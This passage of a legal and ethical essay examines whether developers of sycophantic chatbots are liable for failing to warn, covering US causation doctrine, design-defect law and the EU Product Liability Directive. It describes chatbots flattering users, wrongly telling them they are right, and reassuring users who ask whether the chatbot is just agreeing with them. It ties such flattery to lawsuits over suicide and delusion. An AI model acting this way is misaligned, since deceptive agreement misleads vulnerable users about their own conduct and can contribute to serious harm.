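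Lawyers disagree about whether the presumption is fair. Bexis (2015), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, objects that people "disregard adequate warnings all the time." The law review article *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* argues that sellers have too little incentive to warn about unavoidable risks unless courts presume causation.

Both sides have a point when a warning would help only a few people. Suppose that 10,000 users come to harm and that a banner would have saved 500 of them, but nobody can tell which 500, so each user can show only a 5% chance that it would have helped. Without the presumption, all 10,000 lose their cases, and the developer pays nothing for 500 injuries it could have prevented. If the presumption applies and the developer fails to rebut it, the developer pays for all 10,000 injuries, including the 9,500 that the banner would not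 have prevented.

California plaintiffs must also show that the warning would have reached them. In *Huitt v. Southern California Gas* (2010), the plaintiffs let gas flow from a water heater's pipe for more than two minutes, unaware that the odorant in natural gas can fade. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *A warning about your failure-to-warn case*, the court accepted that they would have acted differently if they had known. They lost because they had no evidence that a warning from the gas company would have reached them. A chatbot user can meet this requirement more easily by pointing to a possible notice in the chat window. A parent who never opened the app would have to explain how the developer could have reached them, for example by email when the child signed up.

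### Himes v. Somatics

California's Supreme Court clarified how to prove causation for medical products in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (Groban, 2024). Michelle Himes had severe depression, and at least nine drugs had not helped. Her doctor gave her electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to induce a seizure, 26 times. She said she had been told only about short-term memory loss, and that the device's maker, Somatics, should have warned her doctor about permanent amnesia and brain damage. A federal trial judge ruled for Somatics because the doctor's testimony indicated that he would have recommended the treatment even with that warning.

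Justice Groban, writing for a unanimous court, held that Himes could prove causation even if her doctor would still have recommended the treatment. She could do so by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment. Groban chose this objective test because injured patients tend to believe, in hindsight, that they would have refused. But he acknowledged that it may be rare for a prudent patient to refuse a last-resort treatment that a doctor thinks could save their life.

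Groban limited the objective test to drugs and medical devices, so it's unclear whether a California court would apply it to a chatbot. Boranian, another defense-side blogger, complains that plaintiffs are already trying to stretch the decision. The test might help some families, because they wouldn't need testimony from a user who has died. Groban mentioned this advantage. The test also allows for the person's circumstances, so a jury could consider how a prudent but isolated 16-year-old would have responded.

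*Himes* also suggests a problem with warnings about sycophancy. Groban reasoned that courts must consider that a doctor can calm a patient's fears about a warning. Likewise, a user who sees a banner about flattery might ask the chatbot whether it is just agreeing with them, and a sycophantic model might assure them that it isn't. A plaintiff would then have to show that the banner would have outweighed the chatbot's reassurance.

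### How weak labels affect a lawsuit

A developer facing a failure-to-warn claim would probably cite the banner experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. In California, the developer could argue that the plaintiff can't prove causation. In a state with the heeding presumption, it could use the experiment to rebut the presumption, though a judge might want evidence about the particular plaintiff rather than an average.

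The presumption also fits some warnings better than others. A jury can easily imagine someone obeying "do not breathe spray," but it is much less clear how a user would obey "this chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong." A plaintiff would do better to propose a warning that includes an instruction, such as "describe the dispute neutrally," and argue that following it would have produced a different answer.

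A plaintiff could also argue that a warned user would have stopped using the chatbot, and so wouldn't have had to resist its flattery. The two banners that mentioned sycophancy made participants slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Assuming roughly normal answers, the larger effect, 0.15 standard deviations, means that a randomly chosen participant who saw the banner would be less keen to return than one who saw no banner about 54% of the time. That isn't enough to prove that any one person would have quit. But the experiment covered a single conversation, while several of the lawsuits concern months of use, during which a user has many chances to leave.

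The argument is stronger when someone else could have intervened. Megan Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI had she known its dangers, though her case settled before she had to prove it. Nothing in the experiment contradicts her claim, since a parent isn't the person being flattered and may be able to take the app away.

The same experiment helps a plaintiff who claims that the design was defective. If labels leave the chatbot's influence largely intact, the developer can't easily argue that a label would have made the product safe enough. The plaintiff must still prove causation by showing that a less sycophantic model would have prevented the injury, but the evidence that redesign works is better than the evidence for labels. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, changing what the chatbot said changed how people judged their own conduct. Nobody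 has run a comparable experiment on delusions or suicide.

K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) reports that plaintiffs increasingly attribute their injuries to a chatbot's guardrails, default settings and marketing, partly to avoid a dispute over whether its replies are protected speech. It also cites California's AB 316, which addresses developers' attempts to avoid liability by blaming an AI system's autonomy.

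### Why a warning doesn't replace a safer design

Under comment *l* to § 2 of the Restatement, a manufacturer generally has to design a danger out of its product if it reasonably can and a warning would leave much of the danger in place. According to the commentary, a warning may fail because it doesn't reach users, because they don't pay attention, or because they lack the motivation to follow it. The last reason applies well to sycophancy, since users have little motivation to doubt an answer that clears them of blame.

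The Texas Supreme Court relied on this comment in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded and injured him. A label on the tire warned against doing this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. Martinez argued that the manufacturer could have used a stronger bead, the inner edge that holds a tire on its rim, as competitors did. He didn't claim that the label was inadequate. The court upheld the verdict in his favor. By this reasoning, a developer could display a perfect warning about sycophancy and still lose in court if it could reasonably have trained a less sycophantic model.

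California's courts use their own tests for design defects. Under one from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In the cases against OpenAI, the company could therefore have to justify a tendency that it has publicly called a mistake.

Comment *l* doesn't relieve manufacturers of the duty to warn about dangers that remain after every reasonable improvement. GPT-5, for example, was still sycophantic after OpenAI had trained it to be less so. But only a better design can protect people who never see the screen, such as Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her.

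### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European law will soon make a similar rule explicit. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault if a product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider labels and instructions, among other things. But according to recital 31, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe." Recitals aren't binding, though courts use them to interpret the articles.

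The directive settles several questions still disputed in American courts. Software is a product, even if people use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Terms of service can't exclude liability. Claimants can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, which could include psychosis, but not for a damaged friendship alone.

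A claimant must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the link is likely, and the developer can then try to disprove it. When the alleged defect is the sycophancy itself, the claimant doesn't have to prove what they would have done after reading a warning. This avoids the main weakness of an American failure-to-warn claim.

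Developers could still argue that a chatbot's bad answer is only information, which is not a product under the directive. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice applied the earlier directive to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. A claimant could answer that a sycophantic model, unlike a newspaper that prints one mistaken column, keeps producing the same kind of error because of how its developer trained it. No court is known to have decided this question for chatbots.

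The release of a better model doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. A court may also reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, so a developer might use a clear warning to argue that the user should have known better.

The old rules still cover versions put on the market before December 9. An update can count as a new product if it substantially modifies the software. This generally means that it changes the software's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer's original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also makes the software riskier or dangerous in a new way. Lawyers will probably argue about which chatbot updates meet that definition.

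Many of the EU's 27 member states are late in writing the directive into national law. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) later announced a vote in the German Bundestag for October 8, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that week that the law had passed. The German rules will cover apps and AI systems from December 9, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

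The delay matters because people generally can't sue a company under a directive that their country hasn't adopted, although courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. National differences will remain after the delay ends. Reed Smith reports that Finland won't let companies argue that the science of the time couldn't have revealed a defect, while Germany mostly will.

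### What a less sycophantic chatbot would do

Developers can reduce sycophancy in training by penalizing unwarranted agreement, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. They can also change how the chatbot responds. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest including several perspectives in a reply, or having the chatbot interview the user before it validates anything.

In the Christmas quarrel, a chatbot that asked questions might begin with "Did you know how your brother's wife would feel about hearing this now?" and "Could you have told her privately first?" The user might reach the forum's verdict without the chatbot stating it. But the questions work only if the user answers honestly, and someone who wants a quick answer may find them irritating. A chatbot that gave several views could describe how the wife might have heard the news, but that would be unhelpful if the facts clearly favored one side.

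Neutral questions draw less sycophantic answers, so the developer could also have software rewrite each request for approval as a neutral question before the model answers, without waiting for the user to press a button. The software might remove details that matter, so the developer would need to compare answers with and without the rewriting.

Training can also overcorrect, leading a chatbot to blame people who did nothing wrong. In the earlier example, a chatbot told 51% of users who were in the wrong that they were right, and did the same for an assumed 90% of those who were in the right. Suppose that retraining lowers these rates to 20% and 75%. With 1,000 users in each group, 310 fewer of those in the wrong would hear that they were right, but 150 more of those in the right would hear that they were wrong. The chatbot's overall accuracy would rise from about 70% to 78%, but the new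 errors could still be serious if they fell on people already inclined to blame themselves.

Developers also worry that users will dislike the result. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold. The company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers, then made GPT-5 warmer. It said its tests found no increase in sycophancy, which would mean a model can become friendlier without agreeing more. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* that found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

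However, a chatbot can be warm without approving of what the user did. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies influenced people about as much in a neutral tone as in a warm one, so a developer could keep the kind tone and change what the chatbot concludes about the user's conduct. Some users would still prefer to hear that they were right. In a design case, a developer could count their satisfaction as a benefit, but a jury might give it little weight if those users didn't know the advice was biased.

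### Whether people are owed the truth anyway

Even if a specific warning changed few people's behavior and no court required it, a developer might still owe it to users as a matter of honesty. The argument runs as follows:

1. People use chatbots to help make decisions that are theirs to make, such as whether to apologize or leave a partner.
2. A company that invites people to rely on its advice should tell them any important fact it knows about how far they can trust that advice.
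3. A tendency to take the user's side is such a fact.
4. The developer should therefore tell users about it, even if most of them will carry on as before.

*Himes* offers some support for the second premise. Groban wrote that once a doctor has explained the risks, weighing them against the patient's own hopes and fears is "reserved to the patient alone." The doctor has to explain them even to patients who will probably agree to the treatment. The comparison is limited, because patients can win damages for a doctor's silence only if the information would have led them to refuse. The moral duty to disclose is therefore broader than the right to compensation. A user's quarrel is also less serious than brain damage, so the duty should cover only important flaws.

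Critics can object that a warning that doesn't work mainly shifts blame to users, because the developer can say it told them and has less reason to fix the model. OpenAI, for example, has already cited its terms of use and a help page in its defense against Adam Raine's parents. Ibrahim and colleagues also caution that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection."

Disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Similarly, a banner warning users that a model flatters them might make its developers feel freer to train it that way, though the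 banner wouldn't affect the model itself.

One reply is that people other than users also need the information, and they don't have to resist flattery in the middle of a conversation. Sewell Setzer's therapist didn't know he was using Character.AI, and a therapist who knew about such chatbots' tendencies would have had a reason to ask whether he used one. Parents could use the information to decide whether a child should have an account. A school or employer could compare products before buying one, and a regulator could check whether a flaw was getting worse.

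This reply supports disclosure, but not necessarily a banner. A therapist won't see a notice on a patient's phone, and a school needs test results rather than a one-sentence warning. The argument for telling users directly still has to rest on their right to know and the benefit to the minority who would act on the information.

The best answer to the objection about blame is to separate the duty to disclose from the question of who is liable. Under comment *l* and recital 31, a warning doesn't excuse a design that the developer could reasonably have made safer. Where courts apply such rules strictly, a developer can disclose a flaw without escaping responsibility for it. The critics are right to be suspicious of warnings that provide a complete defense.

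Respect for users' choices can also conflict with redesign. A lonely or grieving person may want a chatbot that takes their side, and a developer that removes all sycophancy denies them that option. The developer could instead offer a supportive mode that users must turn on, with a plain statement that the chatbot will be on their side and shouldn't be used to settle disputes. The developer should switch this mode off when a user shows signs of delusion or talks about hurting someone, because the user's choice may then harm other people.
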